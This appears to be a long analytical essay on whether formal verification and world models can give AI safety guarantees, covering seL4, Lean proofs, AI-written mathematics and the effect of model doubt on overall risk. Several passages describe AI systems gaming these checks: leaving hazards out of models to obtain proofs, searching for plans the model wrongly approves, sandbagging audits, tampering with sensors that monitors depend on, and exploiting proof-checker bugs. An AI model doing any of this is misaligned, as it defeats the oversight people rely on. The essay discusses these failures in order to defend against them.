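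Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle extend this idea to mathematics and software in general. Someone first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language. A person or an AI system then looks for a proof by any method. The proof is a long chain of elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each one follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the whole proof. Users can also export a proof and check it with a separate program, as Lean's chief architect explains in a talk (de Moura (2026), *Lean*).

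Users still have to trust the kernel, and in July 2026 Lean's developers fixed two serious bugs in theirs. Either bug would have let a malicious program get a false theorem accepted. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's release notes (2026). Ramana Kumar found the second, which worked even against the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have that bug but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both at once, according to Lean's next release notes (2026). An honest prover would be very unlikely to produce such a proof by accident. An AI system under strong pressure to get proofs accepted might produce one, so the checker has to withstand attacks as well as errors.

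### The measured case of seL4

The best-documented example of a large checked proof is for seL4, the microkernel mentioned earlier. It runs with full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can do unlimited damage. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) describe how the seL4 team used Isabelle to prove that the kernel's C code meets a formal specification.

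Gernot Heiser, who co-wrote that paper, corrects some widely quoted figures in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post on his blog, microkerneldude. The 200,000 lines of proof include parts that software generated, and the 20 person-years include work on tools that other projects can reuse.

| Part of the project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and writing the microkernel | 8,500 lines of C | 2.2 person-years |
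| Writing the main specification | 4,900 lines for all specifications | 4 person-months |
| Proof specific to seL4, written by hand | 165,000 lines | 11 person-years |
| Reusable tools and libraries | not counted here | 9 person-years |

The proof found many errors that people had missed. Before the stage that covered the C code began in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had uncovered 16 defects in that code. The proof uncovered another 144. An earlier stage of the proof had led to about 500 changes in the specifications, roughly half of them to fix bugs.

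The results have also held up in practice. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that in the helicopter tests mentioned earlier, the attackers started with full control of an ordinary operating system running on top of seL4 but could not break out of it to affect the critical parts. The same team had successfully attacked versions of the test vehicles without these protections. CompCert, a C compiler, also comes with a correctness proof. In a passage quoted on seL4's website, researchers who tested C compilers report that the version of CompCert then under development was the only one they had not found producing wrong code, after six years of processor time spent testing it.

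The proof's main benefit is reliability, more than saved reading. Human inspectors often miss a third or more of the errors in code, whereas a checked proof leaves no mismatch between the code and the specification, as long as its assumptions hold. At the five minutes per line assumed earlier, reading the 4,900 lines of specification would take about 410 hours, compared with about 710 hours to read the 8,500 lines of C code with no proof at all. Reading the 165,000 lines of proof would take almost seven years, but Isabelle makes that unnecessary.

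Klein and colleagues found that longer programs need proportionally longer specifications, so the specification of a large system could be too long for people to read. Their solution is to prove short, general properties of the specification. One is integrity, meaning that no program can change data without permission. A reader who cares only about integrity can check that short statement and skip most of the specification's detail.

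The same approach would only partly help with a world model. A team could prove that heavier rain never makes a flood less likely in its model, and a failed proof would expose a mistake. But the original cellar network has this property and still gives the wrong risk.

### What the seL4 proof assumes

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code, on one type of processor, are correct.
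- About 1,200 lines of code that start the system leave it in a correct initial state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The low-level code manages the processor's caches correctly.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't overwrite the microkernel.
- The team has identified every condition needed for its treatment of the microkernel's own memory access. Isabelle does not force this list to be complete.
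- The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak.

People have reviewed the assembly and start-up code by hand. Both are short, and a competent engineer could understand every item on the list, so this is a good example of reducing the work left to people.

The last item is false, as the project team acknowledges. The proof covers secrets that leak through stored data, but the model doesn't represent how long operations take, so a program might learn something about a secret by timing the system's responses. This is the same kind of error as the missing arrow in the cellar network, except that computer scientists already knew about timing leaks. The team could therefore document the omission, which the proof itself doesn't show.

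seL4 is also an unusually easy subject. People designed the hardware, its makers publish manuals for it, and one copy of a processor behaves much like another. An equivalent list for a model of an epidemic would have to include how people respond to a lockdown, which nobody can look up in a manual.

### How proof effort grows

Matichuk (2018), in *Automation for Proof Engineering*, found that proofs grow much faster than the statements they prove. The size of a statement here means the number of different definitions it depends on. Across 15,018 lemmas, or intermediate theorems, from seL4 and other projects, proof length grew roughly with the square of statement size, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Measurement and Estimation*. Klein and colleagues also found that effort is proportional to proof length, so effort should grow with the square as well:

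effort ≈ c × (size of specification)²

Here c is a constant that varies widely between projects. The relationship is much weaker if researchers count definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. In a wider study of about 200 collections of proofs, it held for only about 50, though these were mostly about software.

Heiser finds the quadratic growth in proof effort intuitive, because proving that a program always keeps some property requires considering every piece of data that could affect that property and every piece of code that could change that data. The number of missing arrows in a network grows with the square of the number of variables for much the same reason.

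By this rule, a specification ten times as long as seL4's would take 100 times as much work, or about 1,100 person-years. Dividing it into ten independent modules would reduce the work to about 110 person-years, plus the time needed to prove that the modules fit together. But Heiser doubts that anyone could divide seL4 this way, because nearly everything in it is connected to everything else. Models of the world often have the same problem. The nuclear reviewers found that earthquakes and shared cooling water connect parts of a plant that engineers had designed to be separate.

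### AI systems that find proofs

In 2025, Heiser saw almost no chance that the automatic solvers of the time would soon verify anything as complex as seL4. Language models have since changed the outlook for automated verification. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that uses a language model with conventional proof tools to prove up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4.

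*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, 2026) describes Aria, a system that uses Claude Opus 4.7 and is unrelated to the UK agency ARIA. Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs that run several tasks at once. It also proved all 318 lemmas of another library, of which earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight.

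Claude wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The proof is 13 million lines, nearly 80 times as long as the proof people wrote for seL4. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. The company Axiom then used AI to produce a checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics.

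Quadratic growth matters much less when machines write the proofs. If an AI system can write 13 million lines in 11 days, it may soon be practical to prove that a plan is safe according to a large world model, at least where a proof exists. People would still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they needed.

### Reading the theorem

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years formalising proofs in Lean, explains how this can go wrong in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. In one example, two lines of code appear to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement in the code is false. Lean still accepts it as a definition, and someone would find the mistake only by reading the code carefully or trying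 to prove the statement.

A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous, because it can be proved. Heiser's example is a program that sorts a list of numbers. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be a list of whole numbers in increasing order, with the same length as the input. A program that turns every list of three numbers into 0, 1, 2 meets this specification. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules out that program, but still allows one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. In both cases, a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the faulty program meets its specification. A complete specification must also require each number to occur equally often in the input and the output.

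The same gap appears in the AI-written mathematics. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything. Six OpenAI papers from December 2026 construct infinitely many exotic four-dimensional spheres, but the Lean proof shows only that one exists, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

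Checking a theorem's statement can also take a lot of reading. The file that states Axiom's theorem depends on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the theorem its meaning, and reading them at five minutes a line would take about 470 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions, those of the 26 sporadic groups. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard library.

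Both are longer than seL4's specifications, which people wrote and then corrected over four years of proof work. So AI has reduced the share of a project that people must read but increased the total amount they must read.

### A valid proof and a true model

Buzzard adds that the AI's proof of the theorem is the strongest evidence that Axiom's definitions are correct. Mathematicians already knew that the classification was true, so if the AI had defined one of the groups wrongly, the formal statement would probably have been false and therefore impossible to prove.

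Safety proofs lack this protection. Leaving a hazard out of a world model usually makes a system easier to prove safe. In the pit example, suppose a storm cuts the power when the water is just below 14 cm. With the pump off, 4 cm flows in each hour, and after two hours the water is nearly 22 cm deep. The certificate is still valid, because all four steps follow from the stated assumptions. A developer who added power cuts to the model would lose the proof and have to buy a battery or a second pump. An AI system rewarded for producing safety proofs would therefore have a reason to leave power cuts out.

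The Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water flow, show how a theorem can be true of a model but not of the world. OpenAI says that about 10,000 of its AI agents produced, in some 88 hours, a proof that these equations can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that some quantity in them grows without limit. The company had not yet published the proof when The Next Web reported this. No one expects real water to behave this way, because it consists of molecules, while the equations treat it as perfectly continuous and so stop being accurate at very small scales. Such a proof would be a great achievement in mathematics, but only experiments can show where the equations stop describing water.

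The seL4 project makes the same point about its own work. However far a proof is extended, it still rests on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to validate by other means.

### AI-written world models

AI can write programs that are as long as many scientific simulators. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. De Moura describes a general-purpose AI that converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the library's test suite, and the AI proved it correct for every possible input.

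In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI systems translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on logic and programming into another formal language. They translated 97% of the statements and proved those translations correct without human help. People then spent about two days on the six hardest statements, and AI completed the rest. The company estimates that the whole task would otherwise have taken about three person-months. A program derived the specification from the original text, so nobody had to write one.

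In all three cases, people had so little left to check because the AI had an original to match. This limits what the results imply for world models. A translated program is correct if it behaves like the old one, but a model of how a new drug affects people has no original in code. It has to match what happens in patients, and learning that takes experiments and time.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes a way for AI to write world models that a verifier can use. In the paper's example, a robot delivers packages in a warehouse. When the robot encounters something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model writes a short probabilistic program describing how that part of the warehouse might work. A probabilistic model checker then works through the program's possible states and calculates how likely a collision is. If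 the result violates the safety specification, the checker returns a counterexample, and the language model revises the program. The robot then acts and collects new observations, and the process repeats.

The program could be very short, which would make it easier for people to review. Suppose the warehouse has 400 floor positions, one robot and three forklifts. The four machines can be arranged in 400⁴, or about 26 billion, ways. Nobody could read a table with a row for each arrangement, but a person might read the rules of movement in an afternoon. NET-VISA was similarly easy to audit because a few formulas covered the whole planet.

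Delgrange also describes how the method could fail. A robot trained in the main corridor finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe because the robot has never encountered the forklifts that drive there. Delgrange proposes estimating how reliable the model is in each area and treating any route with too little data as uncertified. This would be a sensible precaution in a warehouse, where a robot can easily count its visits to each place. It is harder to apply to a hazard from outside the model, like a power cut. The paper is a research agenda and gives no measured size or accuracy for such programs.

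How much a machine can check also depends on the subject. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, survey more than 400 works on world models and sort them by the kind of laws the models must obey: physical, digital, social or scientific. They note that calculation or simulation can often verify a prediction about physical motion. Scientific models usually need experiments, because researchers only partly know the mechanisms. Screening DNA orders and designing geoengineering schemes, the broadest examples in the guaranteed-safe AI proposal, depend heavily on such partly known mechanisms.

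### ARIA's planned auditing tools

ARIA's programme now concentrates on tools of this kind, to help people check what proofs don't cover. Ammann's thesis describes what the tools should do but gives no measured results for them. The cellar network, which is missing an arrow from rain to pump failure, shows what each tool could contribute.

A counterexample search looks for situations in which the system breaks its specification. It works well for errors inside the model. But if the model has no variable for power cuts, the search can't find a counterexample that involves a power cut.

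A tool that states hidden assumptions in plain words would do better. It could print "this estimate assumes that the pump is no more likely to fail in wet weeks than in dry ones", and most homeowners would see the problem at once. For a large model, however, it might print hundreds of thousands of such sentences, so it would have to show only some of them, and people would not notice the assumptions it left out.

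Provenance is a record of where each part of a model came from and who changed it. An auditor could see that the pump's 5% failure rate is an average over a year, and ask what the rate was in wet weeks. ARIA also wants to keep a history of abandoned versions, which could show that somebody removed power cuts from an earlier draft.

The thesis also proposes monitoring, in which software compares what happens with what the model predicts. The original cellar network predicts that heavy rain and pump failure will coincide in 0.5% of weeks, or about once in four years. They actually coincide in 3% of weeks, or about three times in two years, so a monitor would soon detect the error. But monitoring might not reveal a similar error about a pandemic or a reactor meltdown until the disaster happens.

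### AI auditors

AI systems could also do the auditing, which would remove one of the firmest limits on human review, the time it takes. One person would need about 22 years to consider every pair of variables that MUNIN leaves unconnected. If 10,000 AI agents, as many as OpenAI says it used on the Navier–Stokes problem, each spent five minutes on a pair, they would finish in under five hours. At the same rate, they could check all 187 million sets of three variables in about 65 days. Agents could also read accident reports and research papers to look for hazards missing from the model.

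There is good evidence that AI can find errors that experts miss. GPT-5.6 Sol helped find the first of the Lean bugs, and The Next Web reports that in July 2026 Claude found flaws that expert reviewers had overlooked in two cryptographic algorithms.

People can confirm such discoveries, for example that storms cut the power, without trusting the AI auditor that made them. But when an auditor reports finding nothing wrong, the reader has no evidence to check and has to rely on the auditor's skill and effort. An AI auditor can therefore improve a model without being trusted, but its approval can support a guarantee only if we assume the auditor is reliable. Running 10,000 copies does not remove the need for this assumption. If one copy overlooks a certain kind of hazard because of its training, the others probably will too.

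According to Ammann's thesis, the programme assumes that AI agents can speed up the work without people having to trust them blindly, but how much the agents help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are.

Poor reliability would also be hard to notice, because a short list of errors could mean either that the auditor made less effort than it could or that the model is good.

Developers can measure an AI auditor's performance by planting errors, as researchers did with human inspectors. They could delete a known hazard from a world model and see whether the AI asks for it to be restored. This would usefully test the AI's care and effort, provided it doesn't recognise the test. It would be less informative about hazards nobody has thought of, because developers can only delete hazards they already know to include.

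## How doubt about the model limits the guarantee

People and AI systems may miss an important error in a world model, however carefully they audit it. The real chance of harm therefore depends on the chance that the model is wrong as well as the risk the verifier calculates. When the calculated risk is very small, the chance that the model is wrong usually matters more.

### Splitting the risk in two

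Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two. Their method applies to any scientific argument that a disaster is unlikely, including a safety proof based on a world model. Let H stand for harm and S for the model being sound, meaning that it has no error large enough to invalidate the guarantee. The model is either sound or unsound, so

P(H) = P(H and S) + P(H and not S)

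The chance that two things are both true is the chance of one multiplied by the chance of the other given the first. Applied to both terms, this gives

P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | not S) × P(not S)

The verifier supplies only P(H | S). Suppose it proves that an AI system running a chemical plant has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a major accident. The auditors put the chance that the model is unsound at 1%, and the chance of an accident in that case also at 1%. The overall risk is then

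0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000101

or about one in 9,900. That is roughly 100 times the proved figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. If the developer improved the proof from one in a million to one in a billion, the overall risk would fall by only about 1%. Halving the doubt about the model would nearly halve the risk.

The chance of harm if the model is unsound is the hardest number to estimate, because it can't be calculated from the model. The table varies this number while keeping the doubt about the model at 1%.

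| Chance of an accident if the model is unsound | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | one in 1,000 |
| 1% | one in 9,900 |
| 0.1% | one in 91,000 |
| 0.01% | one in 500,000 |

Even in the last row, the risk is twice what the verifier proved. Physical safeguards such as a blast wall can reduce the risk, provided they work even if the model is wrong.

A model can also overstate a risk, but when the calculated risk is already close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nearly all of any real risk must then come from the chance that the physics behind the estimate is mistaken.

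### How much confidence is reasonable

Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory is adequate, the model applies it adequately to the case, and the calculations are correct. If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model, given theory) × P(calculations)

Machine-checked proofs bring the last factor close to 1 but leave the others unchanged. If the factors had the invented values 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the total doubt would be 2.1%. A perfect proof would reduce it to 1.1%, nearly all of it doubt about the model.

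The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 shows how a model can fail even when the theory is good. Its designers predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. Fallout killed a fisherman on a Japanese boat.

Ord and colleagues take a rough base rate for flawed arguments from an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in top journals get. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. They also examine a safety argument for a particle collider in New York, which put the chance of one kind of disaster at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one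 error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk. After the collider had run for five years, other researchers found a significant flaw in the argument, although their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

Confidence also falls as an argument gets longer. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that an AI system could not help anyone carry out serious cyberattacks. This part had seven components, and being 95% confident in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the confidences and adding up the doubts gave the same figure. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out the method used, describes adding doubts as the more cautious choice. If doubts are added, a world model that depends on 1,000 assumptions can have a total doubt of 1% only if the doubt per assumption averages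 one in 100,000.

Many engineers would not accept any such figure for a machine-learned model. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the view in dependability engineering that nobody can assure the accuracy of the models that machine-learned perception builds for self-driving cars.

A second world model would help a great deal if its errors were independent of the first's. If each model had a 1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both were would be 0.01%. But two models written by the same AI may share mistakes. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave 18,000 tasks to pairs of AI agents. When both agents ran on the same language model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If the errors in two world models overlapped as much, the chance that both were unsound would be about 0.95%,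 so the second model would add almost no protection. Using a different language model for the second agent significantly reduced the overlap.

### Errors that build up over time

The calculations so far treat the model as either sound or unsound throughout. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that may go wrong at any step while the AI system is running. Suppose the chance of this is at most ε per step, and a verifier has proved that the system meets its specification for n steps if the model is right. The model gets through the first step without error with probability at least 1 − ε, through the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and so on. The system therefore meets the specification in the real world with probability at least

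(1 − ε)ⁿ

This falls quickly as the number of steps grows.

| Chance of model error per step (ε) | 100 steps | 10,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| one in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | almost 0% |
| one in a million | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |
| one in 100 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99% |

A cellar pump controller that acts once an hour takes 10,000 steps in about 14 months. For a 99% guarantee over that period, its model may be wrong on no more than about one step in a million. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, testers would have to observe about three million steps without an error. This would take more than 340 years at one step an hour, compared with 35 days for a system that acts every second.

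The bound can be too pessimistic, because it counts every model error as a failure even though many errors do no harm. It can also be too optimistic, depending on how the errors are spread. Suppose the model is wrong at one step in 10,000 on average, and each run lasts 10,000 steps:

- If the model is wrong throughout one run in 10,000 and right in all the others, 99.99% of runs are free of error.
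- If errors strike independently, 37% are.
- If every run contains exactly one error, none are.

The average error rate is the same in each case, so knowing it isn't enough. The bound requires ε to hold at every step, even after a long stretch without errors, and the last case breaks this condition. Bhardwaj and colleagues give the general result for m components that must all work. If nothing is assumed about how failures are related, the guaranteed minimum probability that all m work is zero whenever average reliability is below 1 − 1/m.

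A more serious problem is that an AI system may seek out the model's errors. Suppose the model wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If a planner submits 10,000 different harmful plans, the model has a 63% chance of approving at least one. The planner may well choose that plan if it looks cheap or effective. An error rate measured in ordinary operation is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform against a system that searches hard for plans that pass. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, list this as an open problem for their own method.

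### Conservative models

The main remedy that Dalrymple and colleagues propose is a conservative model, which allows more possibilities than will occur. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), Ammann's defence of the approach, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. This claim can be true without being precise, and it may be enough for verification. In the formula above, widening the model raises the chance that it is sound but also raises the calculated risk, because the verifier has to allow for the worst case the model permits.

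The model can use a range of probabilities where a number is uncertain. It can represent people's behavior by listing their possible actions without assigning probabilities to them, an approach called nondeterminism.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to cross an aisle while a person 6 metres away is walking towards the crossing point. The robot must be clear before the person could arrive. Crossing takes 1.2 seconds when the robot is empty, 2 seconds with a box and 3.5 seconds with a full pallet. In the model, the person can move at any speed up to a limit. The last column gives invented chances that a real person would exceed that limit.

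| Highest speed allowed | Time available | Crossings that pass | Chance the person is faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (walking) | 4 s | empty, box, pallet | 10% |
| 2.5 m/s (hurrying) | 2.4 s | empty, box | 1% |
| 4 m/s (running) | 1.5 s | empty | 0.1% |
| 6 m/s (sprinting) | 1 s | none | 0.001% |

In the last row the guarantee is very easy to believe, but the robot has to wait whenever anyone is that close, so in a busy warehouse it might deliver nothing.

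Widening a range also helps only if it is the right range. In the cellar network, the pump fails in 5% of weeks. A cautious builder might double this to 10%, which raises the calculated chance of a flood from 0.72% to 1.15%. The true figure is 2.6%, because the failures cluster in wet weeks. To reach 2.6% by changing only the failure rate, the builder would have to assume that the pump fails in about 27% of weeks, which its service record contradicts.

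The builder could instead keep the 5% and drop the assumption that rain and pump failure are independent. In the worst case, every failure happens in a week of heavy rain, and the chance of a flood is 4.2%. The true risk is no higher than this. But the same bound would apply to a house where the two are independent and the risk is 0.72%, so a controller there would be judged to exceed a 1% limit that it meets. The builder also has to suspect the independence assumption before dropping it. Ord and colleagues similarly warn that conservative estimates are not enough, because they don't protect against errors in the theory, the model or the calculations.

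A guarantee that makes no assumptions about dependence is especially weak for systems with backups. If three pumps each fail 1% of the time, all three might fail together 1% of the time, so the guarantee is no stronger than it would be for one pump. Data on joint failures can narrow the range of possible failure rates. In a test with four AI agents working in sequence, Bhardwaj and colleagues raised the guaranteed reliability from 25% to 41% by using more measurements of how often the agents succeeded or failed together. But joint failures that cause disasters are usually too rare to measure this way.

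### Caution and usefulness in practice

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simple game. An AI agent repeatedly chose among ten options whose average rewards depended on ten hidden yes-or-no settings. It could learn about the settings from the rewards, but a reward above a certain limit caused an explosion that ended the game. Each of the 1,024 possible combinations of settings served as a theory of how the game worked. A guardrail blocked any option that was too dangerous under at least one plausible theory.

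Over 10,000 games, the agent often caused explosions when the set of theories was narrow, because the guardrail seldom blocked anything. When the set was very wide, the guardrail blocked almost every option, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but also earned little. Sets of medium width did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged over all the theories.

The theorem requires a very wide set of theories. To keep the true theory in the set throughout with 95% confidence, the guardrail has to include theories with as little as about one 20,000th of the total weight of the more probable ones. That figure is for a game with 1,024 theories, and a realistic problem would have vastly more. The theorem also assumes that the true theory is among the candidates from the start. For example, if none of the candidates includes power cuts, even the widest set offers no protection against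 one.

Ammann describes a conservative rule for screening viruses. A model would compare every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a whole human body. If no pair could help the virus enter a cell, the virus could not infect anyone. Ammann acknowledges that the rule would also block some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work. The rule covers only infection, whereas the 2024 paper's specification for DNA screening also covers toxic chemicals.

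People disagree about whether such rules exist for many important problems. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic who attended the workshop behind the 2024 paper, replied under Ammann's post that it was "risible" to claim that models could be both reliably conservative and informative enough to be useful. Ammann expects the approach to work best where the science is solid and the dynamics are not chaotic, such as in power grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and Ammann does not consider it promising for chatbots. Conceding these limits makes the proposal more credible, but they exclude much of what people now use AI for.

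### Shorter time horizons

Certifying a system for only a limited period also raises the bound. At an error rate of one in 10,000 per step, the bound is 37% for 10,000 steps but 99% for 100. However, the bound for 100 consecutive periods of 100 steps is still 37% if nothing changes in between. Short periods help only if the developer uses the pauses to check the model against new observations, correct it or stop.

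Ammann describes a design that needs guarantees over only a couple of steps at a time. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler, more cautious one stands by as a backup. The verifier has to prove only that the system will stay in states from which the backup could still make it safe, not that the advanced controller is safe indefinitely. If the next steps would move the system outside those states, the backup takes over.

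This should work well for a power grid or a robot arm. But it depends on the model being right about which conditions the backup can handle. If the model leaves out power cuts, a second electric pump in the cellar would look like a good backup. The design also requires that recovery be possible, which may not be true once a laboratory has shipped a dangerous DNA sequence to a customer.

### Run-time monitoring

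Hatfield-Dodds calls run-time monitoring an excellent idea, but says it would be pointless if its advocates really believed they had a guarantee. The formula suggests a better reason for monitoring. A proof limits the risk only if the model is sound, while monitoring can reduce the risk if the model is unsound, which is usually the larger part of the total risk.

A monitor can help only if it notices the model's error before the harm occurs. This is realistic for errors that first show up in small, frequent ways, but not for a rare disaster that gives no warning. Ammann cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. Its model represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs and has no proven limit on its error, but a monitor could compare the predicted bounces with real ones.

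Monitoring also involves a trade-off between caution and usefulness. If a monitor checks 1,000 measurements an hour and each check has a one-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm, it will interrupt the system needlessly about once every ten hours. Making false alarms 1,000 times less likely reduces this to about once in 14 months, but the monitor will then miss smaller real errors.

A monitor also depends on accurate records. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when somebody records harm. While the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can distinguish them. If an AI system then disables a sensor, the harm no longer appears in the records, and the data will favour the wrong theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest counting any tampering with the records as a harm, so that a cautious enough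 guardrail could block the first attempt.

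## How far the historical record bears on the proposals

How much to doubt a new world model depends partly on how earlier ones fared. The table compares those earlier models by size, scope, audit and outcome.

| Model | Size | Scope | Deepest documented audit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | Over 500 diseases, about 3,550 findings | Most of internal medicine | A seminar reviewed each disease profile | Found 25 of 43 major diagnoses in hard cases |
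| QMR-DT | 40,740 links | Much the same | Published discussion of its independence assumptions | Exact answers often impractical to compute |
| CPCS network | 448 variables, 908 links | Liver and bile-duct disease | Builders checked it by hand, mainly for consistency | Fairly tolerant of random errors, on simulated patients |
| Pathfinder | 74,854 numbers | Lymph-node disease | Its own expert reviewed many independence assumptions | Best diagnosis in 50 of 53 cases, by that expert's judgement |
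| MUNIN | 80,592 numbers | Nerve and muscle disorders | Automatic consistency checks | Successful in diagnosis |
| WASH-1400 | Two reactors in detail | Accidents at about 100 reactors | Seven reviewers repeated selected calculations | Regulator stopped relying on its overall risk estimate |
| NUREG-1150 | Five plant models | Severe accidents at five plants | Expert panels judged methods and conclusions | No core damage since, which is a weak test |
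| Vogtle assessment | 36 initiating events for one reactor's internal accidents | Accidental hazards at one site | Peer review against a written standard | Many corrections; no accidents to test it against |
| Space Shuttle model | 30 years of flight experience | Loss of one type of spacecraft | None published | Roughly consistent with early losses |
| NET-VISA | A few formulas, about 45,000 fitted numbers | Seismic events worldwide | Analysts check its output, not its numbers | Found 88.5% of events; the older program found 69.7% |
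| Babylon's model | Hundreds of diseases, risk factors and symptoms | General diagnosis | Inside the company only | 77.3% on written cases; doctors scored 71.4% |
| Rare-disease network | 156,168 links | 8,363 rare diseases | None described | Right disease in the top three for 56% of patients |
| Whole-cell model | 1,900 parameters | One bacterium | None on record | Matched broad measurements |
| CovidSim | 940 parameters | A national epidemic | A rerun of the code and a sensitivity analysis | Poor fit to what happened |

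A pessimist could argue from this record as follows:

1. The large models that people reviewed most closely covered narrow subjects.
2. Nobody fully audited the broad ones.
3. The safety proposals need a model that is broad enough and that people have checked.
4. They are therefore unlikely to get one.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that whatever stopped earlier builders will stop later ones.

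The table only loosely supports the claim that narrower models were reviewed more closely. INTERNIST-1 was among the broadest models, yet Myers's seminar went through every disease profile, while MUNIN is far narrower and has no documented medical audit. No model in the table has a documented full audit, which is discouraging. But if the narrow models also went without full audits, the comparison cannot show that breadth was the obstacle.

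The claim about broad models is based only on published work, and Babylon's staff, for example, may have checked far more than outsiders know. "Broad" is also relative, since none of these models covers an economy, let alone everything an AI system might do to a country.

Only some versions of the proposals need both properties. Guaranteed-safe AI at Level 3 clearly needs both. Scientist AI needs the breadth, but people would have to read only its explanations and release rules. In a call for proposals, ARIA (2025) asked for a formal world model of one application domain at a time, which is a much smaller task than modelling the world. But even a full audit of the world model may not be enough. Yu divides the workings of such systems into six stages, from collecting observations to updating on feedback, and errors at any stage can lead to unsafe decisions. The audits in the table mostly concern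 one stage, the model's account of how the world behaves.

### What held earlier models back

The difficulty of checking the models rarely stopped these projects. CADUCEUS, the planned successor to INTERNIST-1, ran out of labour before there was much to check. A lack of computing power limited QMR-DT. Pathfinder was not widely adopted, for legal and practical reasons, and the nuclear industry objects to the cost of assessments like Vogtle's. As machine learning improved, researchers who mainly wanted accurate predictions also had less reason to write large models by hand.

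Few people needed a full audit of a large probabilistic model. A hospital that uses a diagnostic program keeps a doctor in charge, so it has little reason to pay for years of checking. Nuclear regulators had more reason to want their models checked, and they got deeper reviews.

The rare-disease network partly tests whether checking is a limit separate from building. A program did nearly all the building, but the research team describes no audit. This is only one case, and the team had no guarantee to support, so it had no reason to spend years on checking.

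### A small and selected sample

The table's 14 rows represent only about ten independent projects, because QMR-DT and CPCS both grew out of INTERNIST-1 and the three nuclear studies share methods and a regulator. Even if ten independent teams had each tried to get a full audit and failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence, because at that rate ten failures in a row would have a probability of 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%.

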